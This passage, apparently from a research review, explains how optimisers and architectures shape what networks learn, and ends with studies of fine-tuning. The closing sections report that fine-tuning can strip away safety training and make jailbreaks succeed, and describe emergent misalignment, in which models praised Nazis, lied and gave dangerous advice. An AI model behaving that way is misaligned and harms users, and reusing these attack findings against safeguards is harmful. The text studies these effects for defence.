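Training at the edge thus sped up learning on displaced and mislabelled images and slowed it on ordinary ones. A group had to meet two conditions to benefit. One was that its gradient lined up with the sharpest direction, because the cycle at the edge mainly lowers the loss of examples whose gradients point that way. The input-outliers met this condition because the researchers had shifted them all along one line, the difference between the average car and the average truck. When the researchers moved the same images just as far but in random directions at right angles to this line, the gradients no longer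 added up and the advantage largely disappeared.

The gradient also had to persist, which it did under squared error. Under cross-entropy it faded as the network became confident, as in gradient starvation. The input-outliers still pulled along the sharpest direction, but very weakly, and the output-outliers became the only group that gained.

Which groups gain from training at the edge depends on the data. On images of cats and dogs, the boundary points were the farthest from their class averages and gained most. When Kwag and colleagues moved the input-outliers farther out, the input-outliers again gained most. The trade-off weakened with more classes. Input-outliers still gained with two or three classes, but with five or ten, every group did better away from the edge, probably because several sharp directions were competing.

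### Noise that pulls a network into a simpler one

Noise can also hold a network at a setting that isn't a minimum. SGD never changes a neuron whose incoming and outgoing weights are all zero, for the same reason that gradient descent can't leave the first saddle in the linear network from exactly zero weights. Two neurons with identical weights receive identical updates, so they stay identical. Chen, Kunin and colleagues (2023) call such sets of parameters invariant sets in *Stochastic Collapse*. Each set is equivalent to a smaller network inside the larger one, and SGD can't leave the set once it enters.

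SGD can drift towards these sets because its noise gets weaker near them. Suppose each mini-batch multiplies a small weight by either 1.5 or 0.6, with equal probability. The average weight across runs grows by 5% per step. But one step of each kind leaves 90% of the weight, so after 100 steps a typical run has about 0.5% of it left. The average is high only because a few runs grow very large. A typical run shrinks when the average logarithm of the multiplier, known as the Lyapunov exponent, is negative. Chemnitz, Engel and colleagues (2026), in *A Dynamical Systems Perspective on the Analysis of Neural Networks*, use this exponent to describe which zero-loss solutions are stable under SGD.

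Chen and colleagues give an extreme example, using a loss with minima at −1 and 1 and a local maximum at 0. The noise is $\zeta$ times the distance from 0. Runs gather around the two minima when $\zeta$ is small, but once it exceeds about 1.41, every run collapses onto the maximum, which is the opposite of selection for low loss. Unlike genetic drift, the noise vanishes at 0, so it can't move the network away again.

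The effect can stop a network from learning weak patterns. In the linear network of Saxe and colleagues, gradient descent eventually learns every pattern, however weak. With the noise that Chen and colleagues assume, a pattern of strength $s$ grows only if $s$ is above $\eta\zeta^2/2$. If that threshold is 1.5, the network learns a pattern of strength 3 but not one of strength 1. Cutting the step size to a third lowers the threshold to 0.5. The weaker pattern can then grow, starting from the tiny size it has shrunk to. Weak patterns are often accidents of the training data, and Chen and colleagues suggest that suppressing them is why a long period of large steps improves results on new data.

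Two standard image classifiers, VGG-16 and ResNet-18, showed signs of collapse. After training, many neurons in the same layer had nearly identical weights, and larger step sizes usually left fewer distinct neurons. Training longer with large steps before reducing them also left fewer distinct neurons and gave higher final test accuracy, even though the loss had stopped improving long before the reduction. According to the theory, collapse depends on the step size divided by the batch size, so smaller batches should strengthen it, but changing the batch size had complicated effects. The accuracy gains may also have other causes, because the researchers didn't vary the collapse separately from the step size.

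### Survival of the flattest

A related effect occurs in biological populations with high mutation rates. Suppose one type has 10 offspring and every mutation is fatal, while another has 6 offspring and only one mutation in ten is fatal. If 10% of offspring mutate, 9 of the first type's survive and 5.9 of the second's. If 60% mutate, 4 and 5.6 survive. The second type has more surviving offspring whenever the mutation rate is above about 43%, even though it reproduces more slowly.

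Claus Wilke and colleagues tested this in *Evolution of digital organisms at high mutation rates* (2001) with small computer programs that copy themselves and mutate. They evolved two populations from each of 40 ancestors, one with four times the mutation rate of the other. They then let fast replicators that had evolved at low mutation rates compete with slower ones that had evolved at high rates. According to *Validating viral quasispecies with digital organisms*, the slower type always won once the mutation rate was high enough. Wilke and colleagues called this "survival of the flattest" because the winners occupy a lower but flatter fitness peak, where a typical mutation does less harm. The effect also appears among neural networks that reproduce. In *Self-replicating artificial neural networks give rise to universal evolutionary dynamics*, fatal mutations became rarer as the population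 evolved.

"Survival of the flattest" describes gradient descent poorly. A lineage on a steep fitness peak declines because its mutant offspring die, whereas a network leaves a steep minimum because its own next step overshoots. A population also gives up more fitness for flatness as the mutation rate rises, but under full-batch gradient descent a network can stay at any minimum whose sharpness is below the limit set by the step size. In Wu and colleagues' experiments, the networks mostly ended close to that limit.

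Training with deliberate noise in the weights is a better match. In *Variational Learning Finds Flatter Solutions at the Edge of Stability*, Ghosh, Cong and colleagues (2025) study a method that averages the gradients of several randomly perturbed copies of a network. Its objective is the average loss around a setting of the weights, which is roughly the loss at that setting plus half the noise variance times the sum of the curvatures. With noise of standard deviation 0.01, this adds 0.05 at a minimum where the curvatures sum to 1,000 and 0.005 where they sum to 100. The flatter minimum therefore has the lower average loss even if its own loss is 0.04 higher. They also prove that the sampled noise lowers the stability limit below $2/\eta$.

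In biology, a flat fitness peak is associated with tolerance to mutations. Kucharavy and colleagues suggest that flat minima similarly reflect redundancy, where a network recognises the same thing through several features and can lose one and still work. They point out that wide layers and dropout, which randomly switches off neurons during training, both encourage redundancy and seem to produce flatter minima. This fits their idea, but they don't measure redundancy directly.

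### Whether flat minima generalise better

Many researchers believe that flat minima do better on new data. One argument is that new data shift the loss surface slightly, which raises the loss less where the surface is flat. Moving a parameter 0.1 from a minimum raises the loss by 0.025 if the curvature is 5 and by 0.125 if it is 25. In Ghosh and colleagues' experiments, the flatter solutions were more accurate on test images across three kinds of network. Cohen and colleagues explicitly make no claim that sharpness has any connection to generalisation.

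Laurent Dinh and colleagues raised the best-known objection in 2017, which is that sharpness depends on how a network represents a function. For example, suppose a model multiplies its input by $a$ and then by $b$, and is trained to output 1 for the input 1. With the loss $\tfrac12(ab-1)^2$, every setting with $ab=1$ is a minimum with sharpness $a^2+b^2$. The settings (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) compute the same function, but the first has a sharpness of 2 and the second about 100. Sharpness alone therefore can't determine how well a function generalises.

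The step size excludes a function only when every parameter setting that computes it is unstable. In the same example, with a step size of 0.1, the model can't settle at (10, 0.1), but it can compute the same function at (1, 1). If the target were 15, even the flattest setting that fits the data would have a sharpness of 30, so none would be stable and the step size would exclude the function itself.

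Correlations between flatness and accuracy are also unreliable. Maksym Andriushchenko and colleagues found in 2023 that sharpness correlated better with training choices such as the step size than with performance on new data. Kwag and colleagues suggest that the benefit of limiting sharpness depends on which examples dominate the sharpest direction. In their tests, staying at the edge made a network more resistant to small adversarial changes in boundary images when boundary points dominated that direction, and less resistant when input-outliers did. Each of these results comes from a single run, so this is only a possible explanation for the mixed findings.

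Sharp minima can also generalise well. In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025) trained one network on all 60,000 images in a set of handwritten digits, another on a tenth of them and a third on a hundredth. All three networks were at minima of the loss on the smallest set, and the one trained on all the images did best on new digits. But training on the smallest set never led to that solution. They attribute this to the small volume of parameter space that such sharp minima occupy, a volume that grows relative to that of the alternatives as the dataset gets larger.

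Stable minima don't always generalise well. Sharpness is measured on the average loss, so a neuron that responds to only one of 10,000 training images adds just a ten-thousandth of its curvature on that image. A network can therefore use such neurons to memorise individual images and still stay below the stability limit. This is easier with high-dimensional data, because a single neuron can often separate one example from all the others. Kwag and colleagues describe 2025 work by Tongtong Liang and colleagues that found this problem, called neural shattering, in stable minima of two-layer ReLU networks. Rarely active neurons with large weights fit small parts of the data, and the network generalises poorly. According to follow-up work, memorisation is more likely when the shape of the data makes it easy for neurons to isolate individual examples.

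## How much the optimiser chooses and how much the architecture decides

Suppose a model multiplies its two inputs by the weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ and adds the results, and its only training example has the input (1, 2) and the target 5. Every setting with $w_1 + 2w_2 = 5$ has zero loss. These settings also all have the same sharpness, so a large step size can't make some of them unstable and leave the rest. As with the earlier model whose two weights had to add up to 2, the starting point determines where gradient descent ends:

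| Starting weights | Final weights | Length of the final weight vector | Output for the new input (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (1, 2) | 2.24 | 1 |
| (3, 0) | (3.4, 0.8) | 3.49 | 3.4 |

With squared error, the gradient is the error times the input, so every step moves the weights along (1, 2). A model that starts at (3, 0) outputs 3, and adding 0.4 times (1, 2) to its weights raises the output to 5. Training never changes the part of its starting weights at right angles to (1, 2), which is (2.4, −1.2). A model that starts at (0, 0) has no such part, so it ends at the shortest weight vector that fits the example, called the minimum-norm solution. *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) points out that gradient descent from the origin finds this solution in any least-squares problem with more than one exact solution.

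The first model's weights are small because it started at zero, not because the loss rewards small weights. Weight decay would penalise large weights, and both models would then end close to (1, 2).

The update rule also affects which solution training reaches. From (0, 0), Adam's rescaled steps move both weights equally, so it ends near (1.67, 1.67). A rule that only ever changes the weight with the steepest slope ends at (0, 2.5). Each rule finds the smallest solution by a different measure. Gradient descent minimises the sum of squares, Adam minimises the size of the largest weight, and the third rule minimises the sum of absolute values. For the new input (1, 0), the model trained with gradient descent outputs 1, the one trained with Adam outputs 1.67, and the third outputs 0.

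### Classifiers that keep changing after every answer is right

Cross-entropy never reaches zero, because a classifier can always lower it by becoming more confident. So once a simple classifier gets every training label right, its weights keep growing without limit. Soudry and colleagues studied the direction in which the weights grow.

Take a classifier that answers yes when $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$ is positive. It has one training example labelled yes, at (1, 0), and one labelled no, at (0, −2). For simplicity, let the loss on each example be $e^{-m}$, where $m$ is the logit in favour of the correct label. Cross-entropy is almost the same when $m$ is large. Starting from zero, the weights after time $t$ are

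$$w_1 = \ln(1+t), \qquad w_2 = \tfrac12\ln(1+4t).$$

The margin is the distance from the boundary between yes and no to the nearest training example:

| Time | Loss | $w_2/w_1$ | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just after the start | 2 | 2 | 0.45 |
| 100 | 0.012 | 0.65 | 0.84 |
| 10,000 | 0.00012 | 0.58 | 0.87 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0000012 | 0.55 | 0.88 |
| Limit | 0 | 0.5 | 0.89 |

The limit is the largest margin that any boundary through the origin can have. Soudry and colleagues prove that gradient descent approaches the maximum-margin boundary on any data that a linear classifier can separate, from any starting point, if the step size is small enough. The gradient eventually comes almost entirely from the examples nearest the boundary, because their loss shrinks most slowly. The starting weights stop mattering because they are negligible next to weights that grow without bound, whereas in the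 squared-error example the starting point had a permanent effect.

The loss falls roughly as $1/t$, but the direction of the weights approaches its limit much more slowly, as $1/\log t$. Soudry and colleagues suggest that this helps explain why it can be worth training a classifier long after it gets every training example right. They also stress that the result is specific to gradient descent and that Adam has a different bias.

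*Position* (2026) describes a 2020 extension by Lyu and Li to deep homogeneous networks, in which multiplying all the weights by a constant multiplies the output by a power of that constant. Lyu and Li also trained image classifiers and found that a normalised version of the margin kept growing after the training error reached zero.

It is more reasonable to say that training selects for a large margin than that it selects for small weights. Among weight vectors of the same large length, those with a larger margin have a lower loss. Two boundaries that give the same answers on all the training data can therefore still differ in loss.

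### The volume hypothesis

According to both results, the final solution depends partly on the optimiser. On a rival account, the volume hypothesis, the optimiser matters much less. Under this hypothesis, solutions that generalise well fill far more of weight space than those that generalise badly, so most networks found by drawing random weights until one fits the training data, a procedure called guess and check, would also do well on new data. Gradient descent would then succeed for the same reason that almost any other search would.

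Random weights can produce something useful because many weight settings compute the same function, and simple functions have far more of these settings than complex ones. Suppose each weight can be −1, 0 or 1, and a network has 10 hidden neurons, each with 10 incoming weights and one outgoing weight. A function that needs all 10 neurons fixes all 110 weights, apart from the order of the neurons. If a function needs only five, the other five can have outgoing weights of 0, and their 50 incoming weights can then take any values, which gives $3^{50}$ combinations, or about $7 \times 10^{23}$. After allowing for the different orders, the simpler function has about $6 \times 10^{21}$ times as many settings.

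This argument has to change for continuous weights, because a random weight is almost never exactly 0. *Deep lifts* (Madhow and Wang, 2026) adapts it to ReLU networks by placing a copy of a small network inside a large one and giving the spare neurons strongly negative biases, so that they always output zero. The weights leading out of the spare neurons can then take any values, and the copied weights can vary slightly without changing the output much.

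Suppose a network of width $w$ and depth $d$ can explain the data. Madhow and Wang prove that a random network of width $W$ and depth $D$ that fits $n$ examples will, with high probability, have an error rate of at most about

$$\frac{w\,d\,W D}{n},$$

ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. For a network 1,000 neurons wide and 10 layers deep, and an explanation 10 wide and 2 deep, the top line is 200,000. The large network has about 9 million weights, so the bound can be useful with far fewer examples than weights. The result extends to data with some wrong labels, but the guarantee gets weaker as their number grows. Madhow and Wang deliberately study the "dumbest possible" learning rule, to separate what the architecture contributes from what the optimiser does.

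The bias towards simplicity is a property of particular architectures. *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need*, a 2022 paper by Ping-yeh Chiang and colleagues, introduced the volume hypothesis under that name. *Neural Redshift* (2024) disputes that title. Its experiments reproduced the earlier results with squared error in place of cross-entropy, but not with an architecture designed to have no bias towards simple functions. So the results depend on how weights map to functions, not on the loss. The bias towards simplicity helps only if the correct function is simple.

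### SGD compared with random sampling

*Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues, 2020) compares SGD with random networks function by function. The researchers trained a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 neurons to tell even digits from odd ones, using 10,000 images from MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. They defined a function by the labels it gives to 100 test images. There are $2^{100}$ such functions, about $10^{30}$, and all are compatible with perfect answers on the training data.

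They trained the network a million times with SGD, stopping each run as soon as it classified every training image correctly, and counted how often each function appeared. They then estimated how often each function would appear among random networks that fit the training images. This second frequency is a Bayesian posterior, obtained by starting with each function's probability among all random networks and excluding the functions that don't fit the data. They couldn't draw enough random networks to measure it directly, so they used a Gaussian process, a formula for random networks that becomes exact when the layers are infinitely wide.

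The two sets of probabilities were very similar. The same few tens of functions made up 90% of the probability under both methods. Test error averaged 1.88% with SGD and 1.61% with random sampling. Mingard and colleagues conclude that SGD behaves approximately like a Bayesian sampler, and that its bias towards functions that generalise well is mostly present before training. Simply counting the possible functions would give a very poor idea of what training produces, which also bears on arguments that count an AI's possible motives.

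The match is less surprising than $10^{30}$ makes it seem. Both methods got about 98 of the 100 test images right, so the functions differed mainly on a few hard images. Mingard and colleagues also found that they could predict the probability of a combination of errors quite accurately by multiplying the probabilities of the individual errors. Much of the agreement therefore comes from SGD and random networks tending to misclassify the same images.

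Changes to the architecture affected random sampling and training with Adam in the same way. In a clothing classifier, max-pooling, which keeps only the strongest response in each small patch of an image, made one highly accurate function more probable under both methods. The average test error after training fell from 2.25% to 1.96%.

Changes to the optimiser had smaller effects, except for the neural tangent kernel, which approximates gradient descent in an infinitely wide network with infinitely small steps. It never produced any of a group of functions that SGD finds with a combined probability of about a third. The researchers suspect that the infinitely small steps caused this, which would mean that the finite steps of ordinary training affect which functions it finds.

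### The guess-and-check dispute

Chiang and colleagues drew random networks instead of using the Gaussian-process formula, and compared the ones that fit a small training set with networks trained by SGD. After they corrected for the size of the weights, random and SGD-trained networks with similar loss had similar test accuracy. They concluded that the architecture is the main reason networks generalise and that SGD has only a secondary effect.

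Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, traced this result to the starting weights. They found 2,000 networks with each method that correctly labelled 16 images of the digits 0 and 7:

| Method | Average test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Guess and check | 82.8% |
| SGD, starting weights between −1 and 1 | 83.6% |
| SGD, standard starting weights | 96.3% |

Chiang and colleagues had used starting weights between −1 and 1, which are unusually large. Large weights produce large logits, so as soon as the network gets every label right, its loss is tiny and the gradient almost vanishes. SGD then stops improving the network while some training images are still close to the decision boundary. The size of the weights doesn't affect guess and check, because multiplying a layer's weights by a positive number in these ReLU networks changes the model's confidence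 but not its predicted labels.

Peleg and Hein also started SGD from networks found by guess and check. These networks had perfect training accuracy, but further training improved almost all of them on test images. This is strong evidence that the optimiser contributes to test performance, since the architecture, the data and the training accuracy stayed the same.

Making the networks wider improved SGD but hardly changed guess and check. The wider networks trained by SGD also had larger margins. Making the networks deeper made guess and check worse, and SGD either got worse too or stayed the same. All these experiments used two classes and at most 32 training images, because the number of guesses needed rises exponentially with the number of images. Tossing a coin for each label would get all 32 right about once in 4.3 billion attempts.

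Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025) proved in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* that guess and check does worse than gradient descent in some cases. Their task is to reconstruct a hidden table of numbers from a few measurements, each a weighted sum of the entries. In their experiments the table had 25 entries, and the methods received 15 measurements. That isn't enough for an arbitrary table, but every row of this one was a multiple of the same row, so nine numbers described it completely. The model represents the table as a product of matrices, much like the linear networks of Saxe and colleagues.

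As these networks get wider, guess and check gets worse, until it does no better than picking a random network without looking at the data. In a very wide random network, each entry of the table is a sum of many small random terms, so the entries are almost independent. Measurements of some combinations of entries then provide no information about the others. Gradient descent from small starting weights still recovers the table. The proof covers activation functions, such as tanh, for which reversing the sign of the input reverses the sign of the output.

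Greater depth had the opposite effect. A product of many random matrices stretches one direction far more than the others, so almost every row of the resulting table is nearly a multiple of the same row. The hidden table has this same structure. Alexander and colleagues prove that, for linear networks, the probability of failure shrinks in proportion to one over the depth. The theorem covers only tables with this structure, and a more complicated table would presumably fit the bias of deep networks less well.

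The result on width probably differs from that of Mingard and colleagues, who found that very wide random networks did well on images, because the inputs are different. In the table task, the columns are like separate inputs with nothing in common, so a wide random network treats them as unrelated. Two images of a 7 overlap a lot, and a wide random network tends to give similar inputs similar outputs. The result is also consistent with Madhow and Wang's proof, because their bound doubles when the width doubles, so for a fixed dataset it guarantees nothing once the network is wide enough.

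### When random solutions beat trained ones

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks' Generalizability*, reached the opposite conclusion from Peleg and Hein. They borrowed methods from physics, treating each weight as the position of an atom and the loss as energy. Entropy is then the logarithm of the volume of weight space with a given training loss and test accuracy. For each level of training loss, they looked for the test accuracy with the highest entropy, which is the accuracy of a typical network with that loss.

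On 250 MNIST images, with a tiny network of 362 parameters, the typical network scored about 76% test accuracy, compared with 68% for SGD at the same training loss. Typical networks also did better at classifying points on two spirals and at predicting house prices, and were slightly better or about equal on a chemistry task that used a language model. In a regression task, the advantage shrank as the network got wider and disappeared at a width of 1,000. *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network* (Zhang, 2022), an earlier study of the spirals, found that typical solutions improved with depth, unlike those of Peleg and Hein.

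Part of the disagreement may come from how the studies define fitting the data. Peleg and Hein kept any random network that classified all the training examples correctly, however small the margin. Yang and colleagues compared random and trained networks with equal training loss, and limited all the weights to a fixed range. A network with limited weights can reach a very low loss only if it classifies the training examples correctly by a wide margin. The random networks in this comparison therefore already had the wide margins that SGD would otherwise have had to produce.

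### How the gap changes with more data

Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, proposed that the relative influence of the optimiser and the architecture depends on the size of the dataset. They tested training sets of 30, 300 and 600 images with ten classes. Ordinary guess and check could never handle these sets, because random labels would match all 600 images in the largest one about once in $10^{600}$ attempts.

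They used networks in which every weight is either −1 or 1. The smallest had 75,958 weights, and so $2^{75{,}958}$ possible settings. To estimate how many of these settings have each combination of training and test accuracy, they used the Wang-Landau algorithm, which works as follows:

1. Start with a random network and assume that all combinations are equally common.
2. Flip a few weights and measure the new training and test accuracy.
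3. Accept the change with a probability equal to the estimated number of settings with the old accuracies divided by the number with the new ones, or always if this ratio is above 1. If the new accuracies seem a thousand times as common as the old ones, the algorithm accepts one such move in a thousand.
4. Raise the estimate for the current combination, which makes the search less likely to return to it.
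5. Once the search visits all the combinations about equally often, make the adjustments smaller and continue until they are negligible.

The algorithm thus reaches extremely rare networks without having to guess them. The longest run took 645 hours. The researchers then compared the most common test accuracy among networks that got every training image right with the accuracy of trained networks. These are the results in per cent for the smallest network, with Adam as the optimiser in both trained versions:

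| Training images | Random | Trained on full batches | Trained on mini-batches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 digits | 28.5 | 58.7 | 55.9 |
| 300 digits | 66.6 | 83.2 | 78.3 |
| 600 digits | 75.0 | 88.5 | 81.7 |
| 30 items of clothing | 31.7 | 58.8 | 56.3 |
| 300 items of clothing | 62.1 | 76.5 | 69.4 |
| 600 items of clothing | 67.3 | 76.4 | 75.7 |

A network that ignores its input would score 10%. With 30 digits, a random solution scores 18.5 points above that and a network trained on full batches scores 48.7 points above it, so random solutions achieve 38% of the improvement. With 600 digits, they achieve 83%. Most of the benefit of the larger dataset was therefore available without gradient descent. In this network, the optimiser's advantage doesn't come from mini-batch noise, since training on full batches gave higher accuracy.

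As the number of training images increased, the advantage of full-batch training over random solutions, measured in percentage points, shrank steadily in five of the six combinations of network and dataset, but it didn't disappear in any of them. The exception was a deeper network on digits, where the gap grew from 8.3 points at 300 images to 12.6 at 600. On digits, random solutions of the smallest network made 1.7 times as many errors as trained networks at 30 images and 2.2 times as many at 600, while on clothing the ratio fell from 1.7 to 1.4. Some of the narrowing in percentage points on digits therefore only reflects both methods getting closer to 100% accuracy.

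Dataset size alone doesn't resolve the conflict that Pakman and colleagues set out to explain. Yang and colleagues found an advantage for random solutions with only 250 digits, whereas here trained networks were still 16.6 points ahead with 300. The amount of data relative to the size of the network may matter more, since 250 images is a lot for a network with 362 parameters but very little for one with 75,958. That would also fit Yang and colleagues' finding that the advantage faded in wider networks. This is only a guess, because the two studies also differ in other ways, including how they treat training loss.

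Pakman and colleagues point out that networks with binary weights differ from ordinary ones, and that theirs were small. Their largest had about 150,000 weights. Nobody has measured the gap in a large language model, and we can't tell from the trend up to 600 images whether it would close there.

### In what sense training selects a solution

Guess and check is the simplest form of selection. Like Sober's toy, it keeps some candidates and rejects others without changing any of them. It selects for correct answers on the training data, and it tends to keep simple functions because they are so common among the networks that give those answers. In the experiment with 600 digits, guess and check alone produced 75% accuracy. To that extent, "training selected a network that recognises digits" is a claim about the data and the architecture, and would be just as true of a very different training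 method.

Larger margins are a good candidate for explaining the rest of the trained network's accuracy, because they continue to lower the cross-entropy loss after every label is right, and Peleg and Hein found them in the networks that generalised better. If that is correct, training selects for something beyond correct answers. The optimiser can also influence the outcome without any selection. For example, the model that started at (3, 0) ended at (3.4, 0.8) because the training example never affected part of its starting weights.

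The optimiser can affect a network in ways that a good test score doesn't show. *The Grokked Illusion* (2026) compared typical solutions with networks trained by AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay, on arithmetic like the clock-face sums. Both kinds of network had learned to generalise. When the researchers then made them memorise new, noisy data, the typical solutions kept about 95% accuracy on the original task, while the AdamW networks fell to about 75%.

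## What training does to behaviour outside the training data

A network uses the same weights for every input, so a training step that corrects the answer to one question can also change the answers to others. The size of the change depends on how much the answers rely on the same weights.

### How one example changes the answer to another

Let a model with weights $w$ give the output $f(u)$ for a training input $u$ with target $y$. The error is $e = y - f(u)$. With half the squared error as the loss, one step of gradient descent changes the weights by $\eta\,e\,\nabla f(u)$, where $\nabla f(u)$ lists the slopes of the output with respect to each weight. For any other input $v$, the output changes by its own slopes times the change in the weights:

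$$\Delta f(v) \approx \eta\; e\; \nabla f(v)\cdot\nabla f(u).$$

The dot product at the end multiplies the matching slopes of the two inputs and adds up the results. It measures the overlap between the inputs.

In the earlier model that outputs $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, the slope for each weight is the number it multiplies, so the overlap is the dot product of the inputs themselves. Its training example was (1, 2) with target 5. From (0, 0) the error is 5, and one step of size 0.1 moves the weights to (0.5, 1):

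| Other input | Overlap with (1, 2) | Output before | Output after one step |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| (2, −1) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (−1, −1) | −3 | 0 | −1.5 |

None of these three inputs has a target, so training neither rewarded nor penalised the new outputs. Where the overlap is zero, training leaves the model's output unchanged. For example, the version that started at (3, 0) outputs 6 for the input (2, −1) both before and after training.

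The same rule holds for losses. A small step on one example changes the loss on another by minus the step size times the dot product of the two loss gradients. *Stiffness* (Fort, Nowak and colleagues, 2019) measured these dot products in an image classifier with 100 classes. Gradients overlapped strongly for images of the same class, and more than average for classes from the same broader group, although the training labels did not include the groups. There were also signs of a further division between living and non-living things. Once the network began to overfit, the overlaps fell towards zero, until a step on one image no longer reliably reduced the loss even on others of its class.

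The formula is an approximation for small steps, and the overlaps can change as the weights do, though they hardly change in very wide networks trained with small steps. In *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022) tested whether the approximation also describes fine-tuning, which is further training of a trained model on a smaller dataset. Across 14 language tasks, the approximation often held when they phrased the task as filling in a missing word. *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025) cites evidence for a weaker assumption, that the relative influence of one example on others stays roughly stable as a language model is fine-tuned.

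The approximation can also miss damage. If a model is already at the best setting for some behaviour, the slope of that behaviour's loss is zero, so the first-order rule predicts no harm from any small step, even though the loss curves upwards. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) derives a lower bound on the harm to a model's safety training, which grows with the square of the distance fine-tuning moves the weights in a few sensitive directions. Moving twice as far does four times the damage, so a check early in fine-tuning may find very little.

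### Suppressed and removed behaviour

The error term in the formula matters as much as the overlap. Once a small addition to a network makes its answers correct, little error is left to change the older circuits, as in gradient starvation.

Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, studied this in small transformers whose abilities they knew in advance, having either built them in directly or taught them with an artificial language. One model could count how often the letter *a* appeared in a string, and they fine-tuned it to count *b*. In one version of the fine-tuning data, the number of *b*s always exceeded the number of *a*s by the same amount. If that amount is 2, a model can get the right answer by counting the *a*s and adding 2, without counting any *b*s. A model that does this fails on strings where the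 difference isn't 2.

Jain and colleagues call such an addition a wrapper. Deleting a few weights or neurons often removed it, and the model then counted *a*s again. A linear readout from the network's internal values could also recover the old answers. When the researchers retrained the model on some of its original data, the old ability returned within a few training steps, much faster than a model could learn it from scratch. They found similar effects in language models trained on simple children's stories. Their conclusions apply to fine-tuning with a small step size, typically 10 to 1,000 times smaller than in pretraining. Larger steps could change the underlying circuits more.

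They warned that developers might accidentally remove a safety wrapper by fine-tuning a model on something unrelated. *Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2024 experiment by Luxi He and colleagues that fits this warning. Fine-tuning a model on 100 harmless examples whose gradients resembled those of harmful answers raised the success rate of attempts to get harmful answers to over 70%. With 100 random examples, the rate was 13%. The damaging examples were disproportionately lists, bullet points and maths questions. They could hardly have taught the model how to do harm, so it must already have had the ability.

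Reddy and colleagues used the same idea to filter a public dataset of 939,343 fine-tuning examples. They removed the fifth whose gradients were most similar to those of unsafe answers, and compared this with removing the fifth that another language model rated as least safe. After fine-tuning, they attacked the models by adding an optimised string of characters to harmful requests:

| Model | Attacks that succeeded, all examples | Filtered by content | Filtered by gradient |
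|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 47.7% | 47.3% | 37% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 38% | 39% | 30% |
| Olmo 2 1B | 48% | 46% | 41% |

The filter based on overlap reduced successful attacks, even though the gradients came from a different, smaller model. The filter that read the content hardly helped. Most of the successful attacks still worked after the overlap filter was applied, so the examples it removed account for only part of the weakness.

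More generally, a behaviour that appears only under conditions missing from the later training inputs can survive that training.

### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning can also create behaviour that the training data never shows. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models on 6,000 programming tasks in which the assistant gave users code with security flaws they hadn't asked for and didn't warn them. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes how the models then sometimes praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment. Training on secure code didn't cause it. Training on the same flawed code didn't cause it on the standard test questions either when users in the training data asked for the flawed code for a legitimate purpose,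 such as teaching.

*Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, a 2025 paper by Turner and colleagues, used newer datasets to produce misaligned models whose answers were coherent 99% of the time, compared with 67% for earlier models. They found the effect in models with as few as half a billion parameters, and also produced it with a rank-1 adapter. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that engineers train while keeping the original weights fixed, and its rank is the number of independent directions in which it can change a layer. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), models trained on bad medical, financial and sports advice gave misaligned answers on other subjects 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3% of the time.

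Training data don't need to be harmful to produce misaligned answers. *Position* reports that 5.88% of coherent answers were misaligned after fine-tuning on odd tastes in art, and 4.52% after fine-tuning on a taste for toilet humour. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, point out that such rates depend on the choice of questions, judge and threshold, and that most studies use a small set of questions. They compared eight models and 13 datasets, and found that models with similar overall rates can misbehave in very different ways.

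Gradient overlap may explain why the effects of training on insecure code spread to other topics. Reddy and colleagues tested this by comparing the gradients of insecure and secure code with those of harmful answers on other topics. When they picked one insecure and one secure example at random, the insecure example's gradient was closer to those of the harmful answers 60.4% of the time in a Qwen model and 86.5% of the time in a Mistral model, compared with 50% by chance. But these models had already trained on the insecure code, so the overlap could be a result of that training rather than the cause of the spread.

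*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) recorded models' activations, the values their neurons produce for an input, on 822 questions and on the fine-tuning prompts, before any fine-tuning. Questions whose activations were closer to the average for the fine-tuning prompts tended to get more harmful answers after fine-tuning. The rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset, compared with −0.07 for the same models' answers before fine-tuning. The overlap rule predicts roughly this result, because in a layer that multiplies activations by weights, the slope for each weight includes the activation it multiplies, so inputs with similar activations tend to have a large overlap.

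The format of the data mattered too. Li, Dai and colleagues rewrote bad medical advice as functions for the model to complete, and insecure code as advice. Changing the format while keeping the same content lowered the rate of misaligned answers by 52.5% on average. Most of the test questions are requests for opinions or advice, so advice overlaps with them more than code does.

### Why a broad change is easier than a narrow one

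A model could fit bad medical advice by becoming bad at medicine alone. To see why it often doesn't, suppose its tendency to give bad answers is $3s+m$ on medical questions and $3s$ on all others. The weight $s$ affects every topic and $m$ only medicine. Fine-tuning raises the medical tendency from 0 to 1. The gradient raises $s$ three times as fast as $m$, so training stops at $s=0.3$ and $m=0.1$:

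| Solution | $s$ | $m$ | Tendency on medicine | Tendency elsewhere | Sum of squared weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad, from gradient descent | 0.3 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Narrow | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

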